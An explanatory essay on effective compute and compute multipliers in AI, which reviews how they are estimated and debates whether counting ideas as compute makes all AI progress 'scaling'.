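# Effective compute: does counting ideas as compute multipliers make all AI progress "scaling"?

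## How an improvement is turned into a compute multiplier

Effective compute measures the computation behind an AI system, adjusted for how well its developers used it. For more than a decade, developers have steeply increased the number of arithmetic operations used to train AI models. Over the same period, researchers found better network designs, cleaner data and better training recipes, so each operation now contributes more to a model's performance than it did in 2012. Effective compute combines both developments in one measure. If a new method achieves with one unit of computation what an older method achieves with three, researchers give the new method a compute multiplier of three and count a training run that uses it as three times its actual size.

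Forecasters use effective compute to estimate how soon a given level of ability will become affordable to train, and proposals to regulate AI by the size of training runs assume some relationship between computation and ability. The measure also bears on a long dispute about what drives AI progress, in which some people credit the growth of computation and others credit ideas. Expressing ideas as amounts of computation seems to settle the dispute in favour of computation, but whether it does depends on where the multiplier comes from.

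### Training compute, loss and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of the later GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, though the exact figure for GPT-4 is not public.

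A language model learns by guessing the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how bad those guesses are, and is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. No model can bring the loss to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The irreducible loss is what would remain even for a perfect predictor, and a model's excess loss is its loss minus the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss has to be estimated, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a value of 1.9 for their data in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

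Users care about tasks more than about loss, so researchers also report benchmark scores, such as the share of correct answers on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Scores from different benchmarks have no common unit, and even on a single benchmark, a point represents more progress at some scores than at others. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by less than half.

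Suppose a developer fixes the method (one network design, one kind of data, one training recipe) and trains a series of models with more and more compute. Performance plotted against training compute is the method's scaling curve. For loss the curve has a regular shape. Excess loss falls as a power of compute,

$$\text{excess loss} = k\,C^{-a},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $k$ is a constant that depends on the method, and the exponent $a$ is a small number that sets how quickly extra compute pays off. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line sloping down. Benchmark scores behave less neatly. They often climb in proportion to the logarithm of compute over some range, but Davidson and colleagues warned of plateaus, and of tasks on which larger models do worse.

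Each point on the curve should show the least compute the method needs to reach that performance. A developer can waste compute, for example by using a network that is too large for the amount of training text, and a curve drawn through wasteful runs is too flat. Published models often use more compute than the minimum, and the resulting error in the curve affects every multiplier calculated from it.

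### From a gain to a multiplier

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that had little in common except that they helped: a calculator for the model to use, a better prompt, cleaner data for the last stage of training. They asked of each one how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount, and they called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They applied the idea to techniques that developers add after the main training run, but the four steps work for any change of method:

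1. Train a model with the old method, using compute $C$, and measure its performance $p$.
2. Train a model with the improved method, using the same compute $C$, and measure its performance $p^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ with which the old method would reach $p^*$.
4. Divide. The compute multiplier is $C'/C$.

The old method in these steps is called the reference method. A multiplier of 5 means the improved model performs as well as a model trained using the reference method with five times as much compute.

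Steps 1 and 2 are measurements and step 4 is a division. Step 3 is the hard one because it concerns a run that usually nobody has carried out. Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments and used other people's published results, estimated it in two ways. When a small improved model beat a larger unimproved one, the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound on the multiplier, since the reference method would have needed at least the larger run, and probably more, to match the small model. This gave a multiplier above 20 for a small model with access to tools that outscored GPT-3 on several tests. When a paper reported the reference method at three or more sizes and the scores fell on a simple curve, they fitted that curve and used it to estimate the compute needed to reach the improved model's score. The lower bound doesn't depend on a theory of how performance grows, but it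 can be far below the true value. The fitted curve gives a definite number, but that number is only as good as the curve, which sometimes has to be extended well past the largest model anyone trained.

Effective compute is the training compute actually used, $C$, times the compute multiplier over a stated reference method, $C'/C$. The product is $C'$, the compute that the reference method would have needed for the same result. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An effective compute figure is incomplete without the reference method.

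A multiplier can differ between small and large runs, so Gundlach and colleagues wrote it as a function of compute, $f(C)$. In their definition, the improved method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the reference method with compute $C$. Here $C$ is the size of the reference run, whereas in the four steps of Davidson and colleagues both methods start from the same compute and the reference run then grows to $C'$. The two definitions give the same multiplier if the scaling curves are parallel, because $f(C)$ is then constant.

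The choice of starting run matters when the curves have different slopes. Suppose excess loss falls as $C^{-0.10}$ under the reference method and as $C^{-0.11}$ under the improved one, in units in which the two methods tie at $C = 1$. An improved run of 10¹⁰ units matches a reference run of 10¹¹, so the four steps give a multiplier of 10. If we start instead with a reference run of 10¹⁰ units, the improved method matches it with about 1.2 × 10⁹, so $f(10^{10})$ is about 8. Davidson and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity and regarded both definitions as equally valid. However, calculating an improved run's effective compute requires the ratio for that run, here 10. Multiplying by 8 would give 8 × 10¹⁰ units, less than the 10¹¹ units of the reference run it matches.

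### A worked example

Take a reference method whose excess loss falls as $C^{-0.1}$. A researcher finds a change, say a better rule for adjusting the network during training, that lowers excess loss by 10% at equal compute. The reference method catches up at the compute $C'$ for which

$$k\,C'^{-0.1} = 0.9\,k\,C^{-0.1}.$$

The constant $k$ drops out, and so does the size of the run, which leaves

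$$\frac{C'}{C} = 0.9^{-10} \approx 2.9.$$

To get the same 10% from scale alone, the developer would have had to spend almost three times as much.

If the exponent is 0.05 instead, the same 10% cut in excess loss at equal compute gives a multiplier of $0.9^{-20}$, or about 8.2. The reference curve is flatter, so the reference method needs much more compute to match the gain. In general, a change that cuts excess loss by a fraction $r$ has the multiplier $(1-r)^{-1/a}$, where $a$ is the exponent. Because $a$ is small and in the denominator, modest differences in slope produce large differences in the multiplier.

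| Exponent of the reference curve | 5% cut in excess loss | 10% cut | 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 87 |

The top two rows are close to what people have measured. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models), and they cite a comparable study with values from 0.092 to 0.106. They also cite an exponent of 0.154 from a study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data and split text into pieces differently. Across that range, the same 10% cut in loss gives a multiplier of anywhere from 2.0 to 3.1, so two laboratories that agree on how much an idea reduces the loss could still publish multipliers that differ by about 50%.

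On a flat curve, a multiplier of three can correspond to a small change in the model. With the floor at 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.50 has an excess loss of 0.60, and reducing that excess by 10% lowers the loss to 2.44. The multiplier is still a correct measure of the compute needed to get the same improvement. At these exponents, loss falls so slowly with compute that matching even a small improvement takes much more of it (at 0.1, halving the excess loss takes 1,024 times the compute).

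Benchmark scores are converted the same way, but with a different curve. If a score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each gain of a given number of points requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In one case, Davidson and colleagues estimated that 200 times the compute had raised the score by 20 points, so an 8-point improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8. A flatter line would have given a larger multiplier for the same 8 points. With an exponent of 0.01, a 10% cut in excess loss would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 38,000. If extra compute does nothing for the reference method, the division in step 4 has no finite answer.

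### Where the convention came from

Long before deep learning, computer scientists compared algorithms by how much computation they needed. A sorting method is better if it sorts the same list in fewer steps, and makers of commercial optimisation software have for decades timed new versions against old ones on the same hardware. Machine learning researchers mostly reported record scores, regardless of how much compute they used. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, applied the older approach to machine learning by holding performance constant and measuring how the compute required fell.

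"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" used AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, as its baseline. It compared how many operations AlexNet and a series of later networks, retrained from public code, needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That accuracy was 79.1%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half the operations per pass. The required compute had halved every 16 months. This was faster than Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density, which would have lowered the cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

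Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their factor of 44 was uncertain. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They also thought that 44 probably understated progress, because it left out whatever AlexNet itself had contributed.

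The same paper contains an early definition of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than to scale up the models of 2012 until they reached the same capabilities. Scaling up meant using more compute, with larger networks and more data to match, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by 25, the efficiency gain on the AlexNet task up to 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, which was fair, since it applies a factor from image classification to game-playing systems and language models.

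One of the two main ways to estimate multipliers over time is still the one Hernandez and Brown used, which is to fix a performance level, find the models that reach it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast the requirement falls. Gundlach and colleagues use a laboratory version, changing one component of a small model at a time and recording how much compute it then takes to reach a set loss. The approach assumes very little about how performance depends on compute, but its weakness is that the results depend on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers associated with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, showed that this choice could change the estimated pace of progress on ImageNet by about a factor of ten. Algorithms look unimportant at an easy level, because old methods reach it with slightly larger runs, but they seem to account for all the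 progress at a hard level, which an old method might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach.

Their alternative was the other main way, a fitted statistical model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected published image classifiers with their accuracy, year, training compute and amount of data, and estimated how accuracy depended on all of these at once. At the heart of the model is an effective compute budget, in logarithms:

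$$\text{effective compute budget} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute}).$$

A later date and a larger run both increase effective compute, so the effect of one can be expressed in terms of the other. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ at 0.159 and $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ at 0.154, so a year of better methods did about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. They reported that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. This method doesn't require choosing a performance level in advance, but its result depends on the equation.

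Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the approach over to text and produced the best-known figure in the literature. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives the loss $L$ of a language model in terms of its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training text $D$:

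$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and for finite data. Ho and colleagues then replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective quantities that grow with the calendar,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are rates of progress that the data have to supply. Training compute is approximately $6ND$, so effective compute is approximately

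$$6\,N_{\text{eff}}\,D_{\text{eff}} = C\,e^{(\alpha'+\beta')(Y-Y_0)}.$$

The exponential factor is the compute multiplier relative to the methods of year $Y_0$. In this model it depends only on the date, so all runs from the same month get the same multiplier, regardless of their size or how careful the laboratory was.

Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of their statistical model to some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on standard collections of text. In the version they preferred, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that pace gives a little over fourteen doublings, or a multiplier of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Later papers, including that of Gundlach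 and colleagues, apply the 22,000 figure to the whole period from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They did not observe a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000, anywhere in their data, and they did not claim that modern methods could train a tiny model to the level of a huge old one. Their model also cannot separate better use of data from better data, so "software progress", meaning all gains at fixed training compute, describes the result better than "algorithmic progress" does.

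*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a more recent model with the same logic but a simpler curve. Capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute is a straight line, and software progress raises the whole line. The multiplier then depends on the size of that increase divided by the slope, as in the benchmark example above. An appendix covers the possibility that progress makes the line steeper instead, in which case the gain grows with the size of the training run.

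Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper, criticized both methods of estimation in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI. Lines at a fixed level often run through only a handful of models, and a few imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Results from fitted models depend on the models' assumptions, and he singled out his own assumption that software is equally good in every laboratory at a given date. The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho still kept to a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, when post-training (the later training that shapes a model for particular tasks) is included.

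The same four steps apply to an improvement of any size or kind, whether it is a new network design, a cleaner dataset or a cleverer prompt. As long as the reference curve keeps rising, each improvement can be expressed as a quantity of compute. Every system then has an effective compute, and a better system has more of it, whatever made it better. The claim that AI progress is scaling could therefore mean that gains are recorded as compute by convention, that the old methods would have reached the same performance with that much more compute, or that compute caused the progress. The ratio $C'/C$ is the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

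## The case that progress is scaling

People who believe that AI progress is scaling usually point to how neural networks have behaved as they grew and which methods survived as computers became faster, rather than to the ratio $C'/C$. They argue that performance follows smooth curves over many orders of magnitude of compute, and that most new techniques shift the curve sideways without changing its shape. They also argue that the techniques that last are the ones that let researchers use more compute, and that laboratories use the compute a better technique saves for a bigger run.

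### Smooth curves

GPT-3 supplied much of the early evidence. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), admitted to having expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and its loss still fell on the line that smaller models had drawn. Gwern used a fitted formula,

$$\text{loss} = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048},$$

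with $C$ in units of about 10²⁰ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73, and a run a thousand times larger would get to about 1.24. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it cannot hold forever, but in 2020 nobody could see where it would stop.

Gwern inferred from this the "strong scaling hypothesis", that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker hypothesis, that general intelligence needs large models but researchers must still invent each component. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern judged that the strong version was holding up.

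### Sideways shifts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a reported training cost of $6 million. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which describes new ideas as compute multipliers. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A new idea "shifts the curve" of performance against cost. With a compute multiplier of 2, the developer gets to 40% for $5 million and to 60% for $50 million.

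In Amodei's example, a tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a compute multiplier of 2 adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points, at any budget. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, frequently of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. Those would add about 1.6, 6 and 20 points.

Hernandez and Brown's halving every 16 months is a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei guessed that the factor was about 4 a year by 2025, though the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has questioned that figure. If multipliers simply multiply, a factor of 4 takes two medium discoveries or about eight small ones every year. But Amodei was counting in dollars and included better hardware among the things that shift the curve, so his 4 is not strictly a compute multiplier.

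Amodei then applied the trend to DeepSeek. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should be about four times cheaper. He put DeepSeek-V3, the company's main pretrained model, about a factor of 2 behind those models on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been "on trend". He called DeepSeek's engineering innovations genuine but still saw the result as an expected point on the trend line. This is a good use of the idea because it lets us check a surprising event against a forecast. But both factors were his own estimates, and he acknowledged that scaling curve numbers are "a crude average", which leaves out, for instance, how much better Anthropic's models were at coding.

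### Methods that last, and gains that nobody saves

The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton offered a historical explanation for why ideas and compute go together so reliably. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The available compute looks fixed during a short research project, so the obvious way for researchers to improve a system is to build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first. But as computing gets exponentially cheaper over a longer period, the hand-built knowledge stops helping, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes the system.

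Sutton draws examples from across AI. Chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 was built on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning by self-play added. In a speech recognition contest run in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features.

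Ideas still matter in Sutton's account, since search, learning and the design of neural networks for images are all ideas. His claim is about which ideas work best in the long run. His history also suggests that compute can't substitute for every idea. He wrote that the knowledge-based approach "plateaus", and if a reference method has levelled off, no finite compute multiplier will let it match a better method.

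Amodei wrote that when companies find a better method, they put the whole gain into training a more intelligent model instead of spending less, because such a model is worth so much, and that only their finances limit this. Fortune (2026) reported his explanation that even a slight miscalculation in spending could ruin Anthropic. A company with a new multiplier of 2 therefore trains a larger model with the new method, and has little reason to train another with the old method at twice the size. Compute and multipliers have grown together at the frontier, and few runs there show whether the old method could have kept up with more compute.

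### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei holds a more general version of the view, which he dates to an internal document of 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Cleverness and new techniques, Amodei said, do not matter very much, and only a few things do. He listed seven:

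1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down.

Raw compute is one of the seven items. Ho and colleagues, or anyone else using the convention, would count cleaner data, a better objective and more stable training as software progress. So the hypothesis is narrower than its name suggests. It claims that a short list of ingredients matters and that clever ideas outside the list don't matter much. Some items are broad enough to include many clever ideas, so critics can argue that the claim is empty.

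The interview is also in tension with the 2025 essay. If ideas account for all or most of a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, they matter a lot, and Amodei didn't address this there. Both could be right if the discoveries have a large combined effect but each is dispensable, because a laboratory that missed one would find another or buy more chips.

Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into this reading. Amodei's essay separated it from ideas that shift the curve and discussed it under the heading "Shifting the paradigm". From 2020 to 2023 companies mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they also began to scale a stage in which a model practises producing chains of reasoning and receives rewards for correct answers. This stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. In the 2026 interview, Amodei treated the reward objective as one more objective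 that scales. He said Anthropic saw scores rise with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, as other companies had reported for mathematics contests. Patel had pointed out that no public scaling law for reinforcement learning existed. Anthropic's curves may well look as Amodei described them, but outsiders can't check how many orders of magnitude they cover.

### A trillion times the compute

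The claim that old methods would have got there with more compute needs a thought experiment, since nobody will pay for the real one. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a forecaster of AI progress, imagined that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Instead of training GPT-3 with about 10²³ operations, OpenAI trains something with 10³⁵. He asked what people could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas of that time, and sketched five projects:

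- *OmegaStar* enlarges AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game StarCraft, ten-million-fold to about the size of a human brain, and trains it on some 30,000 games and on predicting text, images and video.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* is a transformer with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. Its builders then organise many copies of it into "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks, and breed the best ones over 50,000 generations.
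- *Crystal Nights* evolves creatures in a simulated world that rewards intelligence.
- *Skunkworks* designs machines by simulating and varying them automatically, in far more detail than engineers can afford now.
- *Neuromorph* runs a rough simulation of a scanned human brain and adjusts it over 100,000 generations until something in it works.

Kokotajlo gave 90% odds that this world would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. By his reading, researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model implied about 50%.

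His most useful step was to limit the compute to 10³⁵, because "Can more compute do it?" is only a real question for a specified amount. With unlimited compute, he noted, the answer is trivially yes, since neural networks can approximate any function and a blind search would eventually find the right design.

But unlike a compute multiplier, the scenario doesn't hold the method fixed. Amp(GPT-7), Crystal Nights and Neuromorph all use compute to search for new designs, so part of the invention is automated. Crystal Nights also needs a large idea from people. Cotra had estimated that repeating evolution would take 10⁴¹ operations, so its builders would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. OmegaStar and the first stage of Amp(GPT-7) come closest to running an old method on a bigger computer.

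Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a good objection to Neuromorph in the comments. Applying the same procedure to a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, would cost about $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had made a convincing artificial worm. If so, compute isn't the bottleneck for brain simulation. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people. He conceded that Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still gave it a better than even chance.

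### What the holders leave out, and what would refute them

A modest version of the view is easy to accept: ideas matter, and compute is a convenient unit for measuring how much. For example, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts a gain of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after AI systems fully automate research at an AI company. The gain would come from better algorithms, and it is expressed in compute because earlier years of algorithmic progress are measured in the same unit. Someone can use the unit this way without believing that anyone could have bought the same progress with chips.

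A bolder version of the argument is that ideas and compute are interchangeable, so the old method would have done as well with enough compute, in an amount someone could conceivably afford. Gwern came close to saying this about the transformer. He wrote that recurrent networks, the older design that reads text one step at a time, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage seemed to be mostly efficiency. Kokotajlo was less sure. In a later comment, he listed ways that 12 orders of magnitude more compute might fall short, starting with the possibility that scaling laws break, as "arguably" happened to LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network. He put the chance that GPT-style models would level off within six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%. Both are sympathetic to scaling but differ on whether recurrent networks would have kept improving, and training larger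 LSTMs could show who is right.

Each of them excludes something from the claim. Gwern's hypothesis applies only after someone has found a scalable architecture. Amodei's essay separates changes of paradigm from multipliers, and Sutton leaves out methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Kokotajlo excludes victories that would take an absurd amount of compute.

Gwern was the most explicit about how the scaling hypothesis could have failed. Training might have needed more text than exists, or 100 orders of magnitude more compute. Models might have levelled off at poor performance because abstraction requires a different architecture, or kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. These are real risks, and GPT-3 avoided the early ones. Amodei's stated doubt is narrower. He gives 90% odds to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The remaining 10% is partly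 ordinary disruption, such as a war over Taiwan, and partly uncertainty about tasks whose results are hard to verify, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He would consider his forecast wrong if reinforcement learning succeeded wherever a computer can check the answer but carried over poorly to everything else.

### An age of research?

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the age of scaling is over. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Companies liked pretraining because it was low-risk, since training a larger network with more data and compute would give a better result. But the data is finite, and compute is already so large that he doubted another 100-fold increase would transform everything. He expected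 a return to research, "just with big computers".

He was also uneasy about the word "scaling." Companies had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning. He said that if they found another way of training models, it would be ambiguous whether that was scaling or just a use of their resources.

Sutskever expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thought that anything possible with one was possible without it, "just more slowly", which makes them an ordinary compute multiplier. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the attempt is going, so a model can learn from a wrong turn without waiting for the final answer. His deeper worry was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, while a classmate does nearly as well after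 100 hours and has the better career. He did not estimate how much compute it would take to close this gap. He believes some principle of learning is missing and takes human beings as proof that it exists, but he declined to say what he thinks it is, so others have little to test.

Amodei responded in an interview less than three months later, without naming Sutskever. Patel put a similar objection to him, which he loosely attributed to Sutton: a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built training environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so companies may be "scaling the wrong thing". Amodei replied that pretraining had once looked just as narrow. GPT-1 learned from a small collection of fiction and generalised poorly, and models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and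 prices, which it continued by doing a crude statistical regression, though it had never seen one in that form. He said reinforcement learning was now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. He conceded that people learn from far fewer words than models do, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter, because training does some of what evolution did for humans.

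The precedent is serious, since Amodei saw that transition up close and many people had expected it to fail, but it is still an analogy. Scores that rise with training time on practised tasks show that reinforcement learning scales on those tasks. Sutskever's complaint is that models with strong scores of this sort still fail strangely in ordinary use, though he accepts that compute is a big differentiator when everyone works within the same paradigm. He and Amodei mainly disagree about whether a wider range of training tasks will bring human-like generalisation or whether someone has to discover a new way of learning first. Results on kinds of task that developers kept out of training, measured as the range of training tasks and the compute both grow, would be much better evidence on that question than more rising scores on the trained tasks.

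## The case that the claim is true by definition

Amodei, Sutton and Kokotajlo use evidence to argue that progress is scaling. A critic can reply that measuring progress in effective compute makes evidence unnecessary, because every advance then counts as growth in compute, whatever produced it. The critic is right about the measure, as a short proof shows.

### Why every improvement has a multiplier

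Let $P_0(C)$ be the reference method's scaling curve. A new method reaches a higher performance $p^*$ with the same compute $C$. Assume that $P_0$ is continuous, rises everywhere, and reaches $p^*$ at some larger amount of compute.

The curve $P_0$ is below $p^*$ at $C$ and at or above $p^*$ at some larger amount of compute. Because the curve is continuous, it must equal $p^*$ at some $C' > C$, and because it is rising, it does so only once. The compute multiplier $m = C'/C$ therefore exists, is unique and is greater than 1.

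The same argument gives every system $S$ a single effective compute $E(S)$, defined by

$$\text{performance}(S) = P_0(E(S)).$$

Because $P_0$ is an increasing function, one system outperforms another exactly when its effective compute is larger. "AI progress is growth in effective compute" therefore means only that performance goes up when performance, measured in units of compute, goes up.

The proof makes no assumption about what the developer changed, so it covers even a hand-written program full of expert knowledge, the sort of system Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson. If such programs had beaten neural networks at everything, progress would still have been growth in effective compute, measured against the neural networks they beat. Anson Ho warns in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it more useful elsewhere.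 That gain still counts under the convention, in the same unit as any other.

The proof's assumptions exclude cases where the reference curve is flat at the height $p^*$, so that many values of $C'$ fit, or levels off below $p^*$, so that none does. Gundlach and colleagues allow for plateaus in their formal definition, where the multiplier function may have no value if a method plateaus or, informally, if matching the new method would need infinite compute. Outside these cases, no observation could contradict the claim.

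Much of the evidence for scaling still holds despite this objection. Gwern's observation that GPT-3 fell on the trend line of smaller models didn't rely on a multiplier. The method was nearly fixed, compute was a count of real operations, and the loss could have been higher than the trend predicted. But a smooth rise in effective compute over the years is not evidence that compute matters more than ideas when several changes of method contributed to that rise.

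### The reference method decides the size

A reader raised the same point in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a post from the research organisation Forethought about what might happen once AI systems can do all of AI research. The post argued that fitting 30 years of AI progress into one year would take either about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a "major paradigm shift that enables massive progress without significant increases in effective compute". This confused the reader, who had thought that "by definition if capabilities have gone up, that is an increase in effective compute". The reader suggested that the author might have meant that the old paradigm would need infinite compute to catch up.

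The author meant that the size of a gain in effective compute depends on the paradigm used to measure it. Suppose that in a new paradigm each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. Shifting to that paradigm could bring more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute measured against today's methods, but the same progress might look like only a couple of orders of magnitude measured within the new paradigm.

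Ten orders of magnitude today are three and a third 1,000-fold steps, each of which equals one doubling in the new paradigm. Three and a third doublings are a factor of about 10. So the same improvement is a multiplier of ten billion or of about ten, depending on which scaling curve we use to convert it. Both figures are correct, and the reader was right that effective compute rises either way. But the post's original claim that effective compute need not rise much only makes sense if we know that the new paradigm is the reference.

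The choice of reference also matters for methods that exist. Gundlach and colleagues calculated multipliers for a sequence of modern transformers, including versions with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. They compared these same models with LSTMs, transformers from around 2020, and modern transformers without the mixture of experts. The multipliers and apparent yearly rates of progress changed with the reference.

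### Years, data and copies

If converting ideas into compute shows that all progress is scaling, then converting compute into ideas should show that all progress is ideas. The conversion is just as easy. Suppose, as in the model of Ho and colleagues, that better methods multiply effective compute by a factor $g$ every year. A run that is $x$ times larger then improves performance as much as waiting

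$$\frac{\ln x}{\ln g}$$

years for better methods, with compute fixed. At $g = 3$, about the rate that Ho and colleagues found, a tenfold larger run is worth $\ln 10 / \ln 3$, or about 2.1 years of ideas.

| Yearly software progress | A tenfold larger run | GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's (about 67-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years of ideas | 6.1 years of ideas |
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.8 |
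| 50× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The 2×, 10× and 50× rows are the low end, middle and high end of Ho's best-guess range for software progress. Whichever rate is right, we can give every system an "effective date", the date by which a laboratory with some fixed budget would have matched it through better methods alone. A more capable system has a later effective date, by the same proof as before with time in place of compute. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the million-fold growth in training compute over the decade they extrapolated across is equivalent to 14 years of ideas. Adding the ten years of ideas that researchers actually had gives 24 years of ideas in ten years, with no separate contribution from compute.

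The calculation is as good as the one that turned ideas into compute, though nobody concludes from it that chips don't matter. Researchers already make the measurement it needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses individual models to estimate progress both as a fall in the compute needed for a given capability and as a rise in the capability reached with a given amount of compute.

Data could also be the unit. Suppose the reference method performs best when its parameters and its training text grow in equal proportion. Training compute, which is proportional to their product, then grows with the square of the amount of text. A compute multiplier of 9 is therefore a data multiplier of 3, and the 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute that Ho and colleagues calculated is a growth of about 150,000-fold in "effective data".

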